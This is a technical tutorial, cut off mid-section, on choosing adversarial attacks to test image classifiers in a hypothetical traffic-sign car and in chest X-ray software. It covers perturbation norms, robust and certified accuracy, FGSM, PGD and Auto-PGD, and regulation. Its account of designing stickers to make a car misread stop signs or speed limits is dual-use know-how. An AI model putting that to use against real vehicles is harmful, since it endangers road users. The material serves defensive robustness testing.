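# Choosing adversarial attacks to test and strengthen models in high-reliability applications

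## What an adversarial attack tests and what its result means

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a small or plausible change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model's output wrong. The subject is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces early work on the subject to Kearns and Li in 1988. It dates the demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and the discovery of an effective gradient-based method against neural networks to 2013. Engineers now run the same procedures against their own systems before release, some because they expect a hostile user and others because they want to find failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, so the basic ideas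 are easiest to explain there.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of $C$ classes. A digital image is represented as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The logits are written $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. Suppose an image gets 4.1 for "panda" and 3.8 for "gibbon", and every other logit is much lower. The prediction is "panda", and it stays the same until some change to the image closes the gap of 0.3.

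The inputs at which the top two logits tie form the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. An input's distance from that surface is its margin. (Some works, including *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), use "margin" for the gap between the logits instead.) A two-class linear classifier predicts from the sign of $w^\top x + b$, and an input's margin is exactly $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$. A deep network has no such formula, so testers have to search for the nearest point on the boundary.

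An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits on $\delta$, so that the predicted class is no longer the true class $y$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda" and shifted every colour value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence.

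### A set of changes and a way of searching it

Every attack test starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any error will do. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack can use only its outputs. The perturbation set $S(x)$ specifies exactly what the attacker can change, by including every altered version of the input $x$ that the threat model allows.

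Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fix the set of allowed perturbations, then treat each known attack as one attempt to find the worst perturbation in that set. An attack combines a perturbation set with a search method, and the two are worth keeping separate because a tester can get either one wrong while the other is fine.

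In image work the set is usually a ball: every change whose size is at most a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Size needs a norm, and four are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Take an input with only four values and two ways of changing it:

| Change $\delta$ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
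|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Spread out: (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The concentrated change is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so "robust to small changes" is meaningless unless the norm is specified. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that resists spread-out changes may be much weaker against sparse ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale for images with pixel intensities from 0 to 255, where an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

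A perturbation set can be so large that it includes changes to what the image shows, in which case the model's changed output is not an error. More often, the set has the wrong shape. A malware author does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage and evades the detector, so a small ℓ∞ ball does not describe a real attack on that detector. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using any optimisation.

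Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm balls match real threats poorly. They defend norm-ball tests because a model that fails one is almost certainly weak against realistic attackers, though passing does not imply safety against them. That seems right for images, and it supports using norm-ball attacks as a screen, but not as the only test.

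The search can also be wrong, usually because it is too weak. Search methods look for either the greatest error they can cause within a given $\varepsilon$ (fixed-budget attacks) or the smallest change that causes any error (minimum-norm attacks). Both use queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model, and can stop too early or get stuck.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

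The usual summary of an attack test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Write $\delta^\star(x)$ for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify $x$, with size zero if the model is already wrong. For a test set $D$, the true robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \|\delta^\star(x)\| > \varepsilon \,\big],$$

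where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy. Plotted against $\varepsilon$ it gives the robustness curve, which falls as the budget grows. A single point on the curve can mislead, because the curves of two models may cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved $\varepsilon$ away from the value that a standard leaderboard uses, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm.

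Nobody can compute $\delta^\star(x)$ for a large network. An attack returns some change that works, of size $d(x)$, and that change cannot be smaller than the smallest one. So $d(x) \ge \|\delta^\star(x)\|$ for every input, and putting $d(x)$ into the formula can only raise the count:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, d(x) > \varepsilon \,\big] \;\ge\; \rho^\star(\varepsilon).$$

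A successful attack is conclusive, since anybody can run the model on the altered input and see the error. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. The share of inputs that survive a fixed-budget attack is therefore an upper bound on the share that would survive every change within the budget. An input that survives every such change also survives the one the attack tried, but surviving that one is little evidence that it would survive the rest.

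The gap between the two can be enormous. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, took published defences and attacked them again with stronger methods, including one that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. A defence that cleans images with a denoising network before classifying them had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2 out of 255. Under the new attack it kept 0%. The CIFAR-10 results are more awkward still for anyone who has to pick a model:

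| Defence on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8 out of 255 | Accuracy in the original style of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which purifies the input first | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | just below 47% |

A buyer relying on the first column would have chosen the wrong product. The 47% is only an upper bound, though it held up under a harder test.

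Many failures of this kind come from gradient masking, in which nearby adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. For the same reason, testers run an attack battery, a set of attacks that they score by the worst result found for each input. Adding an attack to the battery can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

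### Certified radii bound the truth from below

A proof works from the other side. A certified radius is a distance around an input within which a proof, or a statistical guarantee, rules out any change of prediction. If the certificate gives radius $R(x)$, the nearest change of prediction lies at least that far away, whatever any attack does or fails to do. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies to at least $r$:

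$$CA(r) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \text{prediction} = y \ \text{and}\ R(x) \ge r \,\big].$$

For the same model, norm and budget, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attacked accuracy. If an attack pushes accuracy below the certified figure, the proof or the code has an error. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this comparison to check its certificates.

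Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, shows what a certificate looks like. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most common answer. If the top class comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

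where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16. Since the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user sets, and it covers the noise-averaged classifier, not the network underneath it.

On ImageNet, the smoothed model reached 67% accuracy on unmodified images and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Even without an attack, we therefore know that its true robust accuracy at that radius is between 49% and 67%. A good attack would lower the upper bound.

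Certificates can understate a model's robustness. Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods scale further but sometimes fail to certify a safe input. For 82 samples in a regression task, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports that an optimisation-based search succeeded at an average of 3.4 times the certified radius. The smallest distance at which an attack could succeed lies somewhere between those two distances.

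The comparison can also mislead when the attack budget and the certified radius use different norms. An ℓ∞ change of $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ values has an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a network intrusion detector, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calculates that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows maximum ℓ2 lengths of 0.19 to 0.26. The certified ℓ2 radii were 0.05 and 0.15, so they did not cover every change that attacker could make. A certificate also applies only to the inputs it was computed for and, as Carlini and colleagues note, proves nothing about new ones.

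### The same search inside training

Attacks also serve to build models. Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered during training, and Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $S$ for the allowed changes, and $L$ for the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the output is. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed inputs it finds.

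The upper-bound problem also applies to this formula. A weak inner search underestimates the loss, and training can then lower the estimate without removing the adversarial examples, because the weights adapt to that particular search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on examples from their one-step attack, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Since the training and the test used the same kind of attack, the error under stronger attacks is at least 17.9%.

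The objective also penalises errors only inside $S$. Training within a fixed budget is therefore a small-noise defence, a method that tries to keep the output stable under small changes. Averaging over noise, filtering and denoising are other examples. A boundary defence, by contrast, is a training method that tries to increase the margin of each input, however large that margin already is.

### Random faults, adversaries and rare failures

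Engineers in high-reliability fields already test with noise such as sensor error, compression, and dirt on a lens. Good results on these tests are weak evidence of general robustness, and the arithmetic of a linear model shows why.

Suppose a model adds up $n$ input values, each multiplied by a weight of size $m$. An adversary who can shift every value by $\varepsilon$ matches the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight, so all the shifts push the output the same way and move it by $\varepsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the output by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, $n$ is 150,528 and the factor is about 388.

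*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a bound of this form for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) concludes that such a classifier can withstand random noise even when its inputs are very close to the decision boundary. The second paper also considers an intermediate case, the worst possible disturbance within a randomly chosen 1% of the input's dimensions. The factor then falls to 10, so noise needs only a little structure to become dangerous.

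An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests the same is true of neural networks, even though they are not linear. As a control, they trained the digit network on images with random noise added instead of on attacked images. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% after training with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, about the same as with no protection.

The remaining reason to attack one's own system is that, as Uesato and colleagues observe, a model with a low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on any given input, which is intolerable where one catastrophic failure is too many. Random sampling would almost never reach such inputs when they are rare, but an attack can search for them directly. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Yet a camera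 that classifies 30 frames a second gets through a billion frames in about 386 days, so at that failure rate a thousand such cameras running continuously would produce two or three failures a day.

An adversarial example shows that a failing input exists within the perturbation set, but that input may be one that no lens, sensor or vandal would ever produce. How often failures occur in service is a separate statistical question, with its own bounds. An attack test also does not replace ordinary accuracy testing, since errors that involve no adversary fall outside the scope of adversarial machine learning, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

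## Deriving the attacks to test from the deployment

A failing input matters only if something in the deployment could produce it. Testers do better to start from the possible harms than from the attacks available in a software library. They list the harmful outcomes, trace which model errors lead to each one, and identify who or what could cause those errors and with what access. They then define each plausible route as a perturbation set with a budget.

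A hypothetical car reads traffic signs with its forward camera. A detector cuts each sign out of the picture and rescales it to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. A classifier then assigns it to one of 40 classes. The car takes a majority vote over the frames in which it sees the sign and passes the winning class to the speed controller.

### From harmful outcomes to model errors

A traffic-sign classifier with 40 classes can mistake one sign for another in 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways, but most of these errors are harmless. Suppose the safety engineers worry that the car will run a stop sign, exceed the real speed limit, or brake hard after reading a limit as too low. The classifier can misread a stop sign in 39 ways. If eight of the classes are speed limits, it can read a limit as too high in 28 ways and too low in another 28, which brings the number of confusions worth attacking to 95.

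An untargeted attack treats all 1,560 alike. It may stop at the first error it finds, such as "no parking" read as "no stopping", and never look for the change that makes the model read a 30 limit as an 80. Given the list of harms, speed limits should therefore be tested with targeted attacks. For stop signs, any error matters, so an untargeted attack is suitable.

The trace has to continue past the classifier. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) points out that perception outputs in such systems feed planning and control with little or no human oversight, so an error can grow as it passes through them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for models that predict the consequences of actions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, its planner picks a path that looks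 clear, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

The rest of the system can also compensate for the model's errors. At 50 km/h, the sign-reading car takes about 2.2 seconds to go from 40 metres to 10 metres before the sign, so it captures about 65 frames at 30 frames a second. A misreading is certain to win the vote only if it occurs in at least 33 of them. A sticker that works only from exactly 25 metres is therefore harmless to this car, and a test that scored single frames would overstate the danger.

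### Who or what could cause the errors

Wang and colleagues separate failures that arise without an attacker from deliberate manipulation. In the example, the first group includes failures caused by fog, a leaning post or a badly calibrated camera. Two attackers also matter. One can alter signs but knows the model only from watching how cars react. The other has copied the weights from a car's computer and can compute gradients away from the car.

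Both attackers can only affect the car through its camera, so they share a perturbation set. The stolen weights help an attacker search that set more effectively. A thorough white-box test therefore covers both attackers, and a black-box test estimates how much harder the attack is without the weights.

An attacker who could change the image data inside the car could replace the whole picture, and would have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its true value. A small ℓ∞ ball doesn't describe any attacker on this car. It is still worth testing as a screen and as a worst-case model of small differences between cameras.

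Lopez Pellicer and colleagues sort threats by the stage of the system's life, the layer of software they reach, and their consequences. Going through these categories is an easy way to find missing attack routes. It will turn up some, such as poisoned training data, that attacks on test inputs can't cover.

### Justifying the budget

The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a convention from research on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and is no basis for choosing a budget for road signs. It is better to base the budget on the limits of the sensor, what people can still read, and what an attacker can physically do.

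The sensor limits which details reach the model. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, one pixel covers 2 centimetres of a sign 40 metres away, and any finer pattern blurs into its surroundings. Engineers can also measure how much sensors differ by photographing one sign under fixed light with many production cameras and comparing the pixel values. If nearly all the differences stay within 4 out of 255, then 4/255 is a defensible ℓ∞ budget for camera variation.

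Alterations have to be small enough that people can still recognize the true label. Testers can show altered signs to drivers for as long as a driver would normally look, and cap the size of the alterations at the point where the drivers start to make mistakes. A sign that drivers also misread is still dangerous, but the remedy is to replace the sign.

The physical difficulty of an attack can tighten the limit further. On a round sign 60 centimetres across, 10% of the face is a square of about 17 centimetres. Someone could stick on a patch that size in seconds, and passers-by might take it for ordinary vandalism. The same person could also steal the sign or cover it completely. Both belong in the hazard analysis, but testing them as attacks would be pointless because no classifier could read a missing or completely covered sign.

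None of these grounds gives an exact budget, so testers should measure the whole robustness curve and mark the justified budget on it. A reader who disagrees with that budget can then look up the model's robustness at a different one.

### Perturbation sets that norms do not capture

Most of the changes that threaten the car are large under every norm. For example, if a 64×64 colour image has one sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by a single pixel changes 64 pixels, or 192 colour values, by the full range. The shift has an ℓ2 size of about 13.9, whereas no change inside an ℓ∞ ball of 8 out of 255 can exceed 3.5. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the shift would include every possible image. It is better to describe such changes by the few physical quantities that produce them.

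**Patches and stickers.** Let $m$ be a mask equal to 1 where the sticker covers the sign and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be the printed pattern. The altered image is

$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot T(p),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value and $T$ stands for everything between printer and pixel, including ink, distance, angle, light and blur. The budget limits the area, number and position of the stickers, and places no limit on how much a covered pixel changes. A realisable pattern uses colours that a printer can reproduce and details large enough for the camera to resolve. One fixed pattern also has to work under many different $T$, so the search maximises the average loss over a sample of viewing conditions. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite stickers on traffic signs and adversarial patches as evidence that attacks can persist across physical conditions and carry over between model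 architectures.

**Rotation and shifts.** Three numbers, an angle and two offsets, describe how a sign is rotated and displaced. Describing a flat sign seen from any viewpoint takes eight numbers, if lens distortion is negligible. Leaning posts, loose camera brackets and imprecise detectors all produce such changes, and surveys of real installations can show how large the changes get. Rotation and shifts alone involve only three numbers, so a tester can try nearly every combination. For example, angles from −15° to 15° in one-degree steps, combined with whole-pixel offsets of up to 4 pixels each way, make 31 × 81 = 2,511 versions of each image.

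**Colour and lighting.** A simple model of lighting changes multiplies each colour channel by its own gain and raises the values to a common power, which brightens or darkens the midtones. The camera's exposure and white-balance logs give the range of values to test. A shadow can be modelled with an outline and a darkness factor, and an attacker could cast one with a board. Lighting can't produce an attack that recolours each pixel independently, because a single lamp or the sun illuminates the whole sign.

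**Weather.** Fog mixes the image with a uniform brightness $A$:

$$x' = t\,x + (1-t)A, \qquad t = e^{-3z/V},$$

where $z$ is the distance to the sign and $V$ is the visibility, taken as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a sign 40 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast. The lowest visibility in which the car may operate sets the budget. Rain and snow also need a density and an arrangement of drops or flakes, so the search covers both. Simulated weather only approximates the real thing, and testers should compare a sample of it with road footage.

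**Compression.** The parameter is the quality setting or the bit rate, and the range is whatever the system's own encoder uses. If the car compresses each frame before classifying it, the tester has to include that step in $T$ in the other tests too. Otherwise the search may find patterns that compression would destroy before they reached the model.

For the hypothetical car, the procedure gives the following list. The numbers are invented, but each represents a measurement or operating limit that the engineers could defend.

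| Hazard | Cause and access | Perturbation set | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs a stop sign or reads a 30 limit as 80 | Attacker who alters signs and sees only how cars react | Up to two opaque stickers | 10% of the sign's face; one design must win the vote between 40 m and 10 m |
| Car runs a stop sign or reads a 30 limit as 80 | Attacker who has the weights and alters signs | The same stickers, designed on a copy of the model | The same |
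| Any harmful confusion | Leaning post, loose bracket or imprecise detector | Rotation and shift | ±15°, ±4 pixels |
| Any harmful confusion | Low sun or wrong exposure | Channel gains and a common power | Gains 0.7 to 1.3, power 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Any harmful confusion | Fog | Visibility | Down to 100 m, below which the driver takes over |
| Any harmful confusion | Heavy load on the camera link | Compression quality | 60 to 95, the encoder's range |
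| Any harmful confusion | Differences between cameras | ℓ∞ ball | 4 out of 255 |

Causes can coincide, as when a vandalised sign stands in fog, so some of these sets also need testing in combination.

### Chest X-rays lead to different attacks

The same procedure gives quite different answers in a hospital. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, argue that test protocols built for natural photographs rarely suit this task. One X-ray can show several diseases of equal importance, so there is no single true class to protect. Radiologists also disagree about labels, and one physician may accept a reading that another considers an error. CheXpert, one of the public datasets they used, has a separate "uncertain" label.

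Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different ones. The paper calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker would have a particular hospital's model and data. An attacker would most likely alter a digital file, so stickers and fog can be left out of the tests, and small pixel changes are more plausible than they were on the road.

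The Luxembourg team reviewed 16 earlier papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. All of them based their conclusions on a single X-ray dataset, nine considered only a two-way choice such as healthy or diseased, and only five tested anything beyond white-box access. The team's experiments covered 18 diseases, seven models and three public datasets, with 5,120 test images from each.

To handle overlapping labels they scored each image by k-accuracy: the share of the $k$ highest-ranked true labels that also appear among the model's $k$ highest-ranked predictions. They then attacked the models with projected gradient descent, a search that follows the gradient in small steps and stays within the budget. On images from the NIH dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 out of 255 and 25 steps, four of the models scored as follows:

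| Training data | Top-1 accuracy under attack | Top-3 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| All three combined | 4.8% | 32.1% |

The NIH model leads on the top-1 measure and the PadChest model on the top-3 measure. The choice of test images matters just as much as the choice of measure. The NIH model's top-1 figure was 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images.

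Some of these figures seem unreliable, however. When the researchers attacked the NIH model with images prepared against other models, its top-1 score stayed between 15.7% and 15.8% whichever model they had used. Since the score barely depended on the attack, it was probably close to the score without one, which would mean that the model made most of these errors even on unaltered images. In another test, top-1 accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, and Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. The top-1 ranking is therefore weak evidence for preferring any of these models.

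Their result on errors of unequal severity is more useful. They built a targeted attack that pushes each prediction towards diseases that rarely occur with the original one. For instance, infiltration often appears on the same X-ray as atelectasis but seldom with pneumothorax. This attack cut the NIH model's top-1 accuracy from 13.8% to 2.7% and the combined model's top-3 accuracy from 32.1% to 11.1%, a weakness the untargeted test had mostly missed.

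However, rarity is only a proxy for harm. Two diseases may rarely occur together but call for the same treatment, so confusing them may do little harm. A hospital would do better to have its clinicians rank the confusions by how much harm they would cause and aim the attacks at the worst ones, much as the car's engineers picked 95 of 1,560 confusions.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify which attacks to test. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, one paragraph covers errors and faults, and another covers attempts by third parties to exploit vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no perturbation budget or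 pass mark, and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses the terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" and the difficulty of applying them.

The requirement does not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Types of system on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

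Harmonised standards could eventually supply the missing detail, since the Act presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

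The hypothetical car falls largely outside the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's motor-vehicle approval laws in Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few provisions apply to products covered by that section, and Article 15 is not one of them. According to the amending law's recitals, vehicle legislation is expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course".

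By contrast, Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk chest X-ray software, because medical-device law is currently in Section A. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would move medical devices to Section B. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a revised version that keeps most of the original proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

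Three industry standards are closer to the engineering, but they don't prescribe a set of attacks or a value of ε either. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as those caused by fog or leaning signs. It excludes cybersecurity threats, though engineers could disagree about whether a sticker on a public sign is one. ISO/PAS 8800 extends road-vehicle safety work to AI components and addresses, among other things, outputs that are not good enough for safe driving. UL 4600, for products that operate without human supervision, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, but sets no pass or fail criteria of its own.

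The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance and sets no test for a manufacturer to pass. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. This makes it a good source of terms for the access column of a threat table.

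## How the main search methods work and what each measures

Once the tester has fixed a perturbation set and a budget, something has to search the set, and no method can search all of it. The methods in common use differ in what they need from the model: gradients, scores or only the predicted class. They also differ in what they return. A fixed-budget attack answers yes or no at one value of $\varepsilon$, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance. Most of them track the logit gap,

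$$g(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

which is positive as long as the model is right and negative once it is wrong.

### An example with a known answer

Suppose a model has two input values and a logit gap of $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$, and that $g = 2$ at the input under test. Write $w = (3, 4)$ for the weights and ignore any limits on the input values. The lowest gap that any change of size $\varepsilon$ can reach is

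$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} g(x + \delta) = 2 - \varepsilon \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm on the weights is therefore ℓ1 when the budget uses ℓ∞, ℓ2 when it uses ℓ2, and ℓ∞ when it uses ℓ1. The gap reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 2 / \|w\|_q$, which is the distance to the decision boundary.

| Norm of the change | $\|w\|_q$ | Distance to the boundary | Smallest change that reaches it |
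|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

A budget of 0.3 is enough to fool this model under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2 or ℓ1. A real network has no such formula, but several of the attacks below repeatedly apply this one to a linear approximation of the network.

### FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD

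The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient of the loss $L$ shows whether raising or lowering each input value makes the model more wrong. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. In the example, both values go down. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the gap falls to 2 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.25 and the attack fails. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it falls to −0.1 and the attack succeeds. The two runs place the boundary between 0.25 and 0.3, whereas a minimum-norm attack would return 0.286.

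FGSM needs the model's weights and takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass to check the result. On a linear model, it finds the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network's gradient describes only the slope at the starting point. If a model errs when an image shifts by 0.1 to 0.2 along some direction but is right again at 0.3, then FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ steps past the error. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the model on every image even with a very large $\varepsilon$. A failed FGSM attack is therefore almost no evidence of robustness. FGSM is still useful for checking the test code, because if an undefended network withstands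 it, the test setup probably has a bug.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any out-of-bounds value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and inside the valid pixel range. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a step of $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap in the example goes from 2 to 1.3, 0.6 and then −0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the gap stops at 0.25 however many steps follow. The formula uses the sign of the gradient, which suits ℓ∞ budgets. Under ℓ2, PGD uses the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

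PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often restart it several times because different starts can lead to different errors. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss, and no run did much better than the rest, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

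The conjecture has held up well for the Mądry team's own networks but much less well for other people's defences. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) gives 44.7% as the claimed robust accuracy of the team's CIFAR-10 model and 44.0% as the lowest figure that any later attack had reached.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step during the run, and the tester chooses only the number of steps. It begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which is long enough to cross the whole ball, and combines three quarters of each new move with a quarter of the previous one. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of these is true:

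- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The wide early gaps give the search a long time to explore the ball before it settles on one region.

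The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Its gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 1, which can happen without the model being any more robust. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves all predictions unchanged, but a gap of 0.3 between the top two logits becomes 300. The other classes then get probabilities of around $e^{-300}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

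This happens with real defences. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 90.2% |
| The same, after dividing the logits by a million | 12.9% |
| The same, with a step of $\varepsilon/2$ instead of $\varepsilon/10$ | 2.5% |
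| Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, with no rescaling or tuning | 0.3% |

Auto-PGD can use a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

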